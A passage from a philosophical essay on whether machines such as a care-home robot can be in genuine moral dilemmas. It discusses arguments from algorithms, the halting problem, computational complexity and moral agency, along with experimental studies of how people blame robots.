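3. A digital computer is a Turing machine, which follows an algorithm and delivers unambiguous results.
4. So a computer cannot do what a person in a genuine dilemma does, and is no model of practical reason.

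Utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total welfare, lets a person choose between two equally good acts at random, for example by rolling dice. If she doesn't choose, she will end up like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equal haystacks. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think a genuine dilemma is too serious to settle at random, and that the choice reveals something about the person who makes it. To illustrate deliberation, they imagine a fire in a school. A teacher must get her class out, but her own child is in the next room. She has duties as a teacher and as a parent, and they doubt that any formula could weigh these for her. Machine learning does not change their view, because a learning system also runs on algorithms. Adding a random number generator does not change it either, because choosing at random gives the system no reasons for its choice.

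Even if all this is correct, it does not follow that a robot cannot be *in* a dilemma. That conclusion also requires the premise that only an agent capable of such deliberation can face one. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld do not defend this premise, and at one point they describe a film robot as being in a dilemma and handling it badly.

The claim about dice can mean two things. It may mean that throwing dice does not cancel the obligation left unmet. This is true almost by definition, but it is equally true of machines. If the robot owed anything to the resident it left behind, that obligation remained after it chose at random. Or the claim may mean that choosing by dice is wrong, which is doubtful in the care home. A coin toss would give each resident an equal chance, unlike going to whichever door the nurse happens to be facing. People might find the coin toss callous, but it is hard to name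 a better method. Choosing by dice does seem wrong for Jim and the teacher, perhaps because their options differ in ways that can be weighed.

The claim about algorithms has a more technical problem. Computability concerns infinite families of questions. For a single case, "print *left*", "print *right*" and "print *neither*" are all short programs, and if one of these verdicts is correct, then some program prints it. A program can also contain a table of verdicts for any finite list of cases. So no individual dilemma is uncomputable. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld need the larger claim that no program could match good judgement across every possible case. That may be true, but dilemmas are not evidence for it, because a conflict with no right answer is different from a conflict whose right answer no program can find.

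An unambiguous result does not rule out a dilemma. The robot's movement is unambiguous, but so is the nurse's. Sophie hands over one of her children, and Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter. People in dilemmas always do something, even if they only stand still, and if that showed there was no dilemma, nobody would ever have been in one. Producing an output also does not show that the output was right, or that the agent had no conflicting obligation. A program can also print an unambiguous description of a conflict. In a case as simple as the nurse's, it could apply Beirlaen's restricted rule and report two separate requirements that cannot both be met.

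### Lives on a single scale

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are more persuasive about the value of lives than about computers. They take their example from the film *I, Robot* (2004). A detective named Spooner and a girl named Sarah are trapped in separate cars sinking in a river. A robot reaches Spooner, who shouts at it to save the girl. The robot calculates that he has a 45 percent chance of survival and she has 11 percent, so it pulls him out anyway, and Sarah dies. Spooner later says that 11 percent was more than enough, and that a human being would have known that.

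They hold that the right to life is absolute, meaning that nobody may weigh a life against other values or other lives. An optimising program has to do this, because it compares all the options on one scale. A humane society refuses to do it, so people will sometimes face conflicts in which they cannot avoid guilt.

The film is an awkward illustration of lives that cannot be compared, because Spooner thinks the robot should have saved the girl, which means that there was a right answer and the robot got it wrong. An engineer could easily program Spooner's answer. Suppose that whoever the robot leaves will die, and that it counts the man's life as 1 and the girl's as *w*. Trying to save him is then worth 0.45 and trying to save her 0.11*w*, so it will go to her if *w* is greater than 0.45/0.11, or about 4.1. With *w* set at 5, the robot does what Spooner wanted. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld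 would presumably like this robot no better, since it counts a child's life as five times a man's. Their complaint is about the kind of scale the robot uses, which could be wrong even if the robot goes to the right car.

To support the claim that lives are beyond comparison, they point out that doctors may not let an injured motorcyclist die so that his organs can save several other patients, and that a judge may not convict an innocent man to deter crime. Most people would agree with both judgments. But the doctors and the judge would be sacrificing one person to benefit others, while the film robot took nothing from Sarah to save Spooner. Emergency doctors who cannot treat everyone do consider who is likely to survive. Strict non-comparability would also imply that a rescuer who can reach either one person or five has no reason to go to the five, which is very hard to believe.

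A weaker version may survive, in which the number of lives and the chances of saving them can sometimes give a rescuer a reason, although the lives themselves have no common measure. An optimising robot that assigns the two fallen residents the same number would then do so because its designers needed a number for each and had no grounds for making the numbers different, not because the residents' claims are equal.

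### A ranking with no gaps

The next version of the argument combines the completeness axiom with Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's claim that utilitarians can be indifferent between two acts but never torn between them. It does not rely on a theory of deliberation.

1. An agent that maximises a utility function has complete preferences.
2. So, for any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent.
3. If it prefers one, it has an answer.
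4. If it is indifferent, it has a tie, and it may take either option.
5. In a genuine dilemma there is no answer, and the agent may not simply take either option.
6. So an agent that maximises a utility function is never in a genuine dilemma.

This is probably the best argument of the three, because it explains why the program always has something to do. But it moves from the agent's ranking in lines 3 and 4 to a claim about morality in line 5. Suppose an engineer adds a tiny bonus for lower room numbers to avoid ties. The robot now prefers saving the resident of room 3 to saving the woman in room 12. Nobody would say that this gives her a weaker claim to help. If the choice between them was a genuine dilemma before the engineer added the bonus, it still is.

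A defender can reply that the utility function is meant to measure the overall strength of the *moral* reasons for each option. A preference would then mean that one requirement overrides the other, and the room-number bonus would be a mistake. This reply is fair, but the argument's first line now assumes that moral reasons can be completely ranked, which people who believe in incomparable values deny. A programmer does not settle that disagreement by assigning a number to each option.

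Even with a correct moral ranking, a tie may still be a dilemma, because when two requirements are equally strong, neither overrides the other. Marcus's doctor faces such a tie. If opponents of dilemmas are right that he has only a disjunctive duty, to do one or the other, then a tie is not a dilemma for the doctor or the robot, and this holds whether or not the agent runs on a program.

The argument also covers fewer machines than it seems to. Many programs, such as Rubinstein's alphabetical procedure, have no complete ranking, and some designers deliberately build agents with several objectives that leave certain options unranked. A person could also have a complete ranking. The nurse in the economist's model has one, and it would be strange if she could escape a moral dilemma by making her preferences more orderly. The completeness axiom does guarantee that an agent always has an option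 its own rule permits, but Sophie was also able to choose and still faced a dilemma.

### A check that may never finish

By contrast, Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that certain machines are not moral agents because they may fail to produce an answer. His argument depends on the halting problem.

Some programs finish and some run for ever. A program that adds up ten numbers will finish, but one that keeps adding 1 with no instruction to stop will not. It is often hard to tell which a program will do. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, a claim from 1742 that no one has proved or disproved, is false. The halting problem is to find a single method for working out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually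 stop.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The proof uses the same method as the program that spoiled the matching game. For any checker, we can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no checker is always right.

Passamonti connects this with moral reasoning, which the psychologists Joseph Paxton and Joshua Greene define as checking a moral judgement for consistency with one's other moral commitments. He directs his argument at machines that infer general moral principles from data about human conduct and then apply them to new cases.

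1. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation, and in time.
2. To reason morally, a machine must check each proposed act against all its earlier commitments.
3. Because of the halting problem, no checking program can determine in advance whether this computation will end.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the machine will always reach a decision.
5. So the machine is not a moral agent.

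If only moral agents can be in genuine dilemmas, it follows that these machines cannot.

Passamonti's example is a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft at a base. It has three commitments: to destroy military targets, aircraft first; to minimise collateral damage; and to respect international law. Its sensors confirm that the aircraft are there. The program checks the act "strike the target site" against these commitments, finds it acceptable and locks the course. Then a group of civilians gathers beside the target, apparently as human shields. The program has to run the check again and choose between striking and aborting. If the second check never ends, the drone carries out the last act it settled on, and the civilians die although no decision was made to kill them in the new circumstances. He says a human operator would always decide, even if the decision was to carry on.

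Turing's theorem gives the drone example little support. He showed that no single checker works for *all* programs. He did not show that any particular program might run for ever, and we can prove that a great many will not. The drone has to check two options against three commitments, and if each of those six comparisons ends, so does the whole check. Passamonti accepts that many of the drone's decisions may be computable, but he worries that nobody can tell which ones, because a machine that has learned its principles from data is inscrutable. But we can sometimes know that a machine will finish without knowing what it will do. Many trained neural networks perform a fixed number of calculations for each input and then stop, however hard those calculations are to interpret.

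The language in which a machine represents its commitments could make their consistency undecidable. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) surveys the options. In propositional logic, which combines whole statements with words such as "and" and "not", a program can always test a set of commitments for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. With twenty relevant facts there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, so the check always ends. In first-order logic, which can also express claims about all or some of the things in an unlimited domain, no procedure works in every case. The same is true of some logics designed for obligations and actions. Another logic of obligation is quick to compute, but only because it severely limits what one can express. A designer can therefore guarantee that the check ends, but only by giving the machine a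 cruder moral vocabulary.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general, since a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem. Fox (2024) replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem behind such arguments does not apply to every trait a machine might have, so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is moral. This argument does not provide a method for deciding it. Fox also defends the view that no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. If that view is correct and human brains are physical, any limits the halting problem places on the drone also apply to its operator.

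The operator might also fail Passamonti's test in more ordinary ways, such as freezing or still thinking when time runs out. If moral agency required a guaranteed decision in every situation, perhaps no one would have it.

The drone's predicament also differs from the failure Passamonti describes. Read strictly, the drone's commitments conflict, because striking endangers the civilians and aborting leaves the aircraft intact. A program could very quickly find that neither act is consistent with all its commitments, and stop. That result looks much more like a moral dilemma than an endless computation does, and it doesn't involve the halting problem.

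### Always an answer, or perhaps never

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld say that computers deliver unambiguous results, while Passamonti says that a computer may deliver no result at all. Taken literally, these claims cannot both be true. Passamonti is right about Turing machines in general, since some never stop. Each *step* of an ordinary Turing machine is unambiguous, but that does not ensure that the machine will reach a result.

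The two arguments are compatible if we read the first as the weaker claim that *when* a computer gives a result, the result is unambiguous. But then they no longer support the view that a program always has an answer. The first objection is that the machine's answers are too definite for moral life, the second is that it may not give an answer, and a machine could have both faults on different occasions.

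For actual robots, a deadline removes most of the tension. No program can tell in general whether other programs will ever stop, but it is easy to tell whether a program will stop within a million steps by running it for that long. An engineer can add a timer that makes the drone abort if the check has not finished after two seconds. As long as the timer works, the drone will always do something definite, and it will spare the civilians in the case where Passamonti's drone kills them. His drone strikes when the computation fails because he made striking the default, and a designer could have chosen otherwise.

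A program with a timer therefore always has an answer, but that answer may come from the default rule, which applies however close the program was to a verdict. The robot in the corridor could also have a timer that sends it left after half a second. If it went left because the timer ran out, that would not be evidence that left was better or that the resident on the right had no claim.

### What limited time does imply

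An undecidable problem is one that no program could solve, even with unlimited time. Stenseke is mainly interested in intractable problems, which a program could solve in principle but not soon enough to be useful.

His introductory example is a salad bar. If each ingredient has a score for taste, choosing the best ones is quick. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but taste horrible together, so finding the best salad means judging whole combinations. Thirty ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1 combinations, just over a billion, and considering one per second would take about 34 years. Acts can interact in the same way. Two medicines might each help a resident but together make her seriously ill.

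The order of acts can matter too, and then the number of possible plans grows even faster. A care robot with ten jobs to do in a night can arrange them in 3,628,800 ways. With twenty jobs there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that examined a billion a second would need 77 years. Even if the robot's utility function ranked every plan and so determined which was best, the robot would have to start work without knowing which one that was.

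A program can also determine an answer that it is unable to find, which weakens the idea that a program always has an answer. A robot in that position faces an apparent dilemma, even if it can never face a genuine one. If "ought" implies "can", the robot is hardly required to find the best plan, though it may well be required to find a decent one.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, based on a long list of results about planning, prediction, strategy, logic and learning. Many of these results depend on the widely believed conjecture that solving some problems is much harder than checking their solutions. The results concern worst cases, which a robot may never face. For some problems, a program can quickly find a solution that is provably close to the best, but for others, including some kinds of reasoning about probabilities, even an approximation is intractable.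 Perfection is also a very high standard. Human nurses don't meet it when they choose among 2.4 × 10¹⁸ plans, but hospitals still employ them.

People rely on rules, and Stenseke expects machines to do the same. A rule such as "answer alarms before doing the laundry" takes almost no time to apply, but it may be wrong in a given case, and a robot that stops to check loses the time the rule would have saved. Stenseke calls the habit of trusting what has worked before "optimistic conservatism". He also points out that much of the computing still has to be done, only earlier, when somebody works out the rule or a machine learns it from thousands of examples. When a machine with limited resources does harm, he adds, we may be unable to tell whether it acted wrongly or was not competent enough to do better.

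None of this explains why the case of the two residents in the corridor is difficult. The robot has only two options there and can compare them almost instantly, so a faster computer, which would help with the twenty jobs, would not help here. Stenseke says something similar about the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people only by an act that seems wrong in itself. He observes that the computation is trivial and that the hard part is resolving the conflict between a moral theory that judges acts and one that judges outcomes.

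## The argument that a machine owes nothing, so the dilemma is its maker's

When the night nurse leaves one resident to die, she fails to meet that resident's claim on her. Many people would say that nobody can have a claim on a robot, any more than on a lift or a fire door. If they are right, the robot has no moral requirements that could conflict, so it can't face a dilemma, whether or not its program always has an answer. Any dilemma in the corridor belongs to the people who put the robot there.

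1. Only a moral agent can be under moral requirements.
2. The care robot is not a moral agent.
3. So the robot had no duty to either resident, and it was not in a moral dilemma.
4. So the conflict falls on the people who designed, deployed or used it.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, but line 4 needs separate support. If a tree falls across a road and traps two drivers, the tree owes them nothing, but it does not follow that whoever planted it faces a dilemma.

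### What kind of agent the robot is not

Line 2 is hard to assess without knowing what would make a robot a moral agent. The philosopher James Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of children in Qatar's camel races. An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations into it. One example is a cash machine, which must hand over the right amount of money. An *explicit ethical agent* applies general ethical principles to different situations and can work out a reasonable resolution when those principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will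 and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

The care robot is an ethical impact agent if someone's life depends on which way it turns. It is also an implicit ethical agent if its engineers limited its grip strength so that it could not bruise anyone. It may even be an explicit one if it starts from a principle such as "help whoever will die without help" and works out how this applies to two people at opposite ends of a corridor. People who think that a machine owes nothing can accept all of this. They deny only that the robot is a full ethical agent, and they assume that only a full ethical agent can owe anything.

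Moor thinks that robots can do without consciousness and free will for most purposes. A chess program has neither, but it plays excellent chess because it gets the right information and processes it well, and he sees no reason why a robot could not make good ethical decisions in the same way. This is a sensible reply to doubts about robots' competence, but it doesn't show that they can owe anything, since a chess program that plays badly hasn't let anyone down. Moor's suggestion about responsibility fits this reading, since it would apply equally to a faulty lift. He says that if an explicit ethical agent malfunctions, we can treat it as the cause of the harm and repair or reprogram it.

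### Consciousness and intention

Kenneth Himma's 2009 article on the criteria for moral agency is often cited for the view that machines are not moral agents because they are not conscious. Himma starts from what he takes to be the standard account, in which a moral agent acts on intentions, chooses freely, and can understand and apply moral rules. He argues that each of these conditions requires consciousness, so whether machines could be moral agents depends on whether they could be conscious.

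Two arguments link what an agent owes to whether it can have experiences. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), mention Robert Sparrow's argument that we can hardly hold a robot responsible if it cannot suffer, because holding someone responsible requires at least the possibility of punishing or rewarding them. Raffaele Rodogno thinks that understanding what "wrong" means partly consists in having certain feelings and knowing when they are justified. If so, a robot without feelings could sort acts into the right categories without knowing what the categories are for.

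Another problem is whether the robot can intend anything. If a loose trolley rolls down the corridor and stops beside one of the residents, it has not chosen her over the other. Someone who thinks the robot's turn to the left is the same sort of event will find it absurd to ask whether the robot should have turned right. Searle's Chinese Room supports this view, because a robot that only matches symbols has no thoughts about the resident and so cannot intend to help her or to leave her. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that Searle did not originally apply the argument to responsibility, but later writers have.

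The usual reply relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. We often predict a complex system best by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals, and many philosophers and most roboticists are content to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to robots on this basis. Moor uses the same idea to explain how we could understand an explicit ethical agent, but he accepts that we can take the stance without supposing that the machine really believes or wants anything. The stance is enough for predicting where the robot will go. But if the robot has intentions only for the purposes of prediction, it may have obligations only for those purposes too, in which case it doesn't really owe the resident on the right anything.

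Hakli and Mäkelä notice that many arguments against robot responsibility have the same structure: choose a capacity, claim that responsibility requires it, and point out that robots lack it. The capacities they list include deliberation, empathy, and weakness of will. Roboticists can always answer that they will build the missing capacity into the next model, and they have said so about nearly all of these. Consciousness may be harder to build than the rest, and there is no agreed test for it. But even if Himma is right, his argument shows only that an unconscious robot owes nothing, and leaves open what a conscious one would owe.

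### The robot that has everything

Hakli and Mäkelä therefore try a different argument. They suppose that engineers have built a robot that is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and adopts those it finds best supported by reasons. They claim that even this robot might not be responsible for what it does, because of how it came to have these capacities.

The idea comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful reflection, cares about many things more than philosophy. Their dean wants another Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. If she reflects on her new way of life, she endorses it. Ann and Beth are now alike in every relevant psychological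 respect, yet Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous. If he is right, an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history.

The argument about robots runs roughly as follows.

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. A value is not authentically an agent's own if it is *compelled*, meaning roughly that the agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to have it.
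3. A robot's makers give it its basic goals, and it cannot get rid of them.
4. So the robot's basic goals are compelled, and it is not responsible for actions that are rooted in them.

Beth lost values that she already had, whereas a new robot has none to lose. Mele's account allows for this difference, because he also imagines a devil who creates an agent whose values are unalterable from the start. The agent may have good reasons for identifying with these values, but the values are still compelled.

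Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the ability to learn does not make a robot responsible either. A robot can learn to behave in ways that surprise its designers, but it needs an objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning, for example, programmers supply a reward function that scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns to get higher scores. Hakli and Mäkelä treat this function as a value that the robot cannot give up. That is too simple for many trained agents, because often the training process uses the reward function and the finished system does not. But the robot still did not choose any values it got from training, so their main point holds.

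An obvious objection is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that autonomy depends on the kind of influence, not on whether there was any. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to question his actions, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we could even imagine this story about a robot.

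This is the weakest point in their argument. They have granted that the robot can reflect on its values and adopt the ones it finds best supported by reasons. If it can do that, it should be able to do what the mercenary did. They might answer that a deeper, unchanging goal always guides the robot's reflection. But the mercenary's change of heart also started from something, perhaps a horror of suffering that he never chose and could not have lost if he had tried. Hakli and Mäkelä add that compulsion does not have to come from another agent. This makes it even harder to explain why engineers compel a robot's values but evolution and a tyrannical father do not compel a son's.

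Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing machines with companies. A responsible agent must control its actions, intend them and know what harm they will do. A machine fails the first condition because its designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so it is like a person who has been covertly manipulated. People design companies too, but Courtenage thinks companies can still be responsible because their human members keep making free choices within them. Hakli and Mäkelä, by contrast, think it is unfair to hold a group itself responsible because its members control its values.

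Courtenage allows one exception, where designers specify a machine's aims so abstractly that their influence is too weak to excuse the machine. This seems right, and it makes the difference between humans and machines one of degree rather than kind. A care robot with a written rule for every alarm would be at one end of the scale. A robot whose makers told it only to look after people, and left it to find out what that involves, would be much closer to the soldier's son, or anyone else's. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, would presumably resist this, since she holds that AI systems depend on human goals and values built into their design and so cannot be morally responsible.

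### Designed but responsible

In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) disagrees with Hakli and Mäkelä and argues that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Gudmunsen draws on *design cases*, thought experiments about agents who seem not to be responsible because somebody designed them. Mele devised a well-known one in 2006, in which a goddess who can predict the future in complete detail assembles a human embryo, atom by atom, so that the adult it becomes will perform a particular act thirty years later. He grows up normally, thinks carefully and does what she planned. Is he less responsible than a man who was conceived in the ordinary way, has the same thoughts and does the same thing?

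Some philosophers say he is no less responsible, because all that matters is how he thinks and decides. Others say he is less responsible, and look for something in his history that ordinary people's histories lack. Still others conclude from the case that nobody is responsible if earlier events settle everything we do. Gudmunsen argues that each reply in the literature can support the design of responsible agents, though some constrain the designer much more than others. If only present capacities matter, the designer has to supply them, but if history matters, the designer may also have to leave the agent room to form or revise its values for itself. Gudmunsen claims that responsible machines are possible, which doesn't imply that anyone has built one.

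Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, sets a lower standard and thinks some robots could meet it. The argument starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of practices such as blame, resentment and praise. Gogoshin asks what these practices can detect and change. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match, and the friend resents it. The resentment gives him no new reason to keep his promises, since he already knew he should, but it stings, and that makes him more likely to turn up next time. In Gogoshin's view, blame directly influences only behaviour, so the standard it enforces is one of behaviour. A robot that reliably followed the moral rules of its society would meet this standard. A stricter one would probably exclude many people as well.

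Gogoshin does not claim that such a robot would have the moral autonomy of a thoughtful adult or deserve the same rights. Even so, it is strange to call a robot responsible because it meets the standard that blame enforces, if blame has no effect on it. Blame is more likely to affect its makers. In reply, Gogoshin first observes that humans need to be sensitive to blame in order to comply, whereas a robot might comply without that sensitivity.

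The behavioural standard also fits genuine dilemmas badly. It treats an agent as responsible because it can be relied on to do what morality demands, but in such a dilemma no agent can do everything morality demands. However reliable the robot is, it would still leave one resident on the floor. Gogoshin's argument may show that the robot belongs to the moral community, but it does not explain what the robot would owe that resident afterwards.

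### Excused, or never obliged

Hakli and Mäkelä, Courtenage and Gudmunsen all disagree about responsibility. Line 1 is about requirements, and someone can be required to do something without being responsible for failing to do it. Suppose that the brainwashed Beth has promised to drive a friend to hospital but stays at her desk, because philosophy now matters more to her than anything else. We might well blame the dean instead of Beth, but it is hard to believe that she had no obligation to go. If she had asked a colleague beforehand what to do, the colleague should have told her to go.

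Beth has an excuse, and people need excuses only for failing to do what they ought to have done. A newborn baby does not need one. If a baby's crying keeps a sick man awake, nobody thinks the baby had a duty to be quiet and an excuse for failing.

If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, the robot that has everything is like Beth. Its history might excuse it for leaving one resident to die, but that does not show that it had no obligation to her. Their argument therefore supports much less than "a machine owes nothing", and it is compatible with the robot's being in a genuine dilemma for which nobody should blame it. Only something like Himma's argument would put the robot with the baby. So the case for line 3 depends mainly on consciousness and understanding, and matters of history and design are largely beside the point. (Some philosophers go further and hold that requirements can bind even a system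 that is not responsible for anything.)

### What the maker has to decide

Even if a robot owes nothing, its maker may not be responsible for what it does. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, describe how nobody might be. Since Aristotle, philosophers have held that people are responsible only for what they control and understand. The makers and users of a machine that learns may have too little control or understanding to be responsible, even jointly. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Some people try to fill it by treating the humans and the machine as a single "hybrid" agent in which the machine carries part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this because they think something that cannot be a moral agent cannot be partly responsible either.

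There is no such gap if an engineer wrote "in a tie, go left" into the care robot's program. She could foresee that someone on the right might die one night as a result, but her decision was very different from the nurse's.

The nurse has two particular people in front of her, while the engineer, perhaps years earlier, chooses a rule for people she has never met. Her rule will apply to every pair of residents who fall at the same moment in any home that buys the robot. If it favours the lower room number, the woman in room 12 will lose almost every tie for as long as she lives there. If it chooses at random, everyone has the same chance. The choice of rule therefore matters, but the engineer can adopt a random one without failing anybody, because when she decides, no resident can complain that it treats them worse than anyone else.

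The nurse could also toss a coin, and that might be fairest. But each resident needed her help, not just a fair chance of getting it, so she may still have wronged the one she left. It would be odd for the engineer to wonder, on the day she finishes the program, which of the future residents she has wronged.

The engineer also has options that the nurse lacks, such as proposing a second robot for each floor or an alarm that wakes a member of staff. Ruth Barcan Marcus thought that accepting the reality of dilemmas gives us a reason to arrange our lives and institutions so that we face fewer of them. An engineer with a year to plan can follow this advice, but it doesn't help a nurse who already faces a dilemma during a night shift.

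Considering many cases together can also change the right answer. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma discusses what she calls the moral proxy problem. When a machine makes decisions in place of a human, it may be unclear which human it represents. It could be the person who would otherwise have decided on the spot, or the designer or regulator responsible for all such decisions. These people may have good reason to treat risk differently.

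Suppose the robot could either save one resident for certain or attempt a manoeuvre with a 60 percent chance of saving both and a 40 percent chance of saving neither. The manoeuvre saves 1.2 people on average, but a nurse might still prefer the certain rescue, and few people would call her unreasonable. A designer who expects a thousand independent incidents like this is choosing between saving 1,000 people and saving about 1,200. The second figure will almost certainly fall between 1,100 and 1,300, so the designer faces almost none of the risk that worried the nurse. But in about 400 of the incidents both residents will die, and one of them would have lived if the robot had done what the nurse would do. The designer can say that her policy saved more people, but it is less clear what someone who was with the residents should say about those deaths.

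Designers may still face genuine dilemmas. A camera in every bedroom would catch more falls but would also record people undressing. If the designer owes the residents both safety and privacy, and neither requirement overrides the other, she has a dilemma. It is different from the one in the corridor, and she may owe both safety and privacy to every resident.

The care home is a better candidate than the designer for the corridor dilemma. It took in both residents and undertook to look after each of them at night. When they fall, it owes help to each but can help only one, because it has only one robot on the floor. This looks much like the nurse's situation, except that nobody at the home decides anything at that moment, and the home chose how many robots and staff to have. If it could easily have afforded more, its managers did wrong long before anyone fell, and they should apologise for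 that. If it had done all that anyone could reasonably ask, its situation is closer to the nurse's, and the earlier question about the unmet claim applies to the home too.

So moving the dilemma to the maker usually replaces it with a different problem, which more often has a good answer. That is a practical reason to pay attention to designers, but it does not show that they faced the nurse's dilemma all along, or who, if anyone, failed the resident who died.

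### How people judge robots in dilemmas

People are quite willing to blame robots in questionnaires, which suggests it isn't obvious to everyone that robots owe nothing. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made what they describe as the first comparison of moral judgments about humans and robots in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*. In two online experiments, a total of 316 participants read about a human or a robot that could save several lives by sacrificing one. They had a stronger expectation that the robot would make the sacrifice, and they blamed it more than the human if it did not. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

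*Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reports three further studies that found much the same asymmetry. Participants considered a dilemma in which four people would die if the agent did nothing and one would die if it acted. They blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and the reverse was true for humans. Participants also seemed to imagine a mechanical robot. When the robot looked more human, people judged it more as they judged a human.

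People and machines differ mentally as well as in appearance. In *Should Robots Kill?* (2015), Hristova and Grinberg tried to remove the mental differences by telling some participants about Keido, a robot from the year 2050 that looks, perceives, thinks, feels and decides just like a human but is made of inorganic materials. Other participants read about a man called Cyril or about MARK21, an automated system that runs a metal plant using the most advanced algorithms. In each story, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workers, and the agent can stop it only by pressing a button that causes another worker's death. In half of the stories, that worker's body stops the trolley. In the others, a heavy container stops it, and the worker dies because he is standing on top.

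Of the 185 people who completed the questionnaire online, 26 failed a comprehension question about the story. The remaining 159 first said what the agent should do. They then learned that it had pressed the button and rated the act and the agent on scales from 1 to 7.

| Agent | Said it should press the button | Permissibility of pressing it | Blame for pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyril (human)** | 70% | 3.7 | 3.1 |
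| **Keido (humanlike robot)** | 76% | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| **MARK21 (automated system)** | 80% | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The differences in the first column could easily be due to chance, so people did not clearly expect different choices from the three agents. They did find the killing more permissible when Keido did it than when Cyril did. The blame scores differed overall, but no difference between any two agents was clear enough to rule out chance, which is not surprising with only about 26 people for each version of the story.

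Keido is close to the robot that Hakli and Mäkelä imagine, which has every human capacity but a different origin. If people do blame Keido less than Cyril, they may share the intuition that origins matter, or they may have found it hard to believe that a robot could feel, despite how the story described it. Hristova and Grinberg suggest that people may be prejudiced about nonliving agents, and their experiment cannot separate these explanations.

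Later studies suggest that people want robots to consider more than the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing is not an option, which makes the dilemma closer to the care home case than the trolley stories are. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing the two people who had caused the accident. So they also expected the robot to consider what those involved deserved.

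*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in many contexts judge AI systems more strictly than humans for the same decisions. Its eight experiments, with 5,837 participants, dealt with end-of-life decisions in medicine. Whether the asymmetry appeared depended partly on how automated the decision was and on the patient's autonomy. Doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself explained part of it. These doubts concern how well a machine will decide, and someone could have them about a new doctor too. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) comes closer to Himma's concern. Across its nine studies, people disliked having machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they thought that machines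 lack a complete mind.

Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska wrote in *When I Choose for You* (December 2025) that it remains unclear whether people apply the same moral frameworks to robots as to other humans. Their study of 20 people did not include a robot because they wanted a baseline for later experiments.

It makes sense to blame a robot for doing nothing only if it ought to have done something. Taken at face value, then, the work of Malle and colleagues suggests that many people regard robots as bound by moral requirements. But someone who thinks the designers are at fault, and has only a scale for blaming the robot, may use that scale anyway. Hristova and Grinberg offer a similar explanation for MARK21's blame score, which was almost as high as Cyril's: people may have been reacting to the harm while holding the system's human designer responsible. People also get angry at printers without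 thinking that printers have obligations.

Even if participants meant exactly what they said, they could be wrong, because majority opinion cannot give a robot obligations. Their judgments matter more to a theory like Gogoshin's, which starts from our practices, than to one like Himma's, which makes moral agency depend on inner experience. But choosing a number after reading about a runaway trolley is a rather weak example of holding someone to account.

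These experiments also use "dilemma" in a broad sense. Scheutz and Malle define a robot's moral dilemma as a situation in which harm results whatever the robot does. This includes conflicts that have a right answer, and most of Hristova and Grinberg's participants thought that the one they were given had one. A better test would use the two residents in the corridor, with no reason to favour either, and would ask about the aftermath as well as the choice, including whether the robot wronged the resident it left and who, if anyone, owes her family an apology. If people named the nurse when a nurse had made the choice, but the care home when a robot had, they would be agreeing with the view that a machine owes nothing, however much blame they assigned to the robot.

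## The argument that conflicting requirements are enough

Suppose the night nurse is too exhausted to feel anything when the second resident dies. She writes her report, goes home and sleeps well. We might find this chilling, but it would be strange to conclude that she was never in a dilemma. Whether she was in one depends on what she was required to do and able to do when the residents fell, not on how she felt afterwards.

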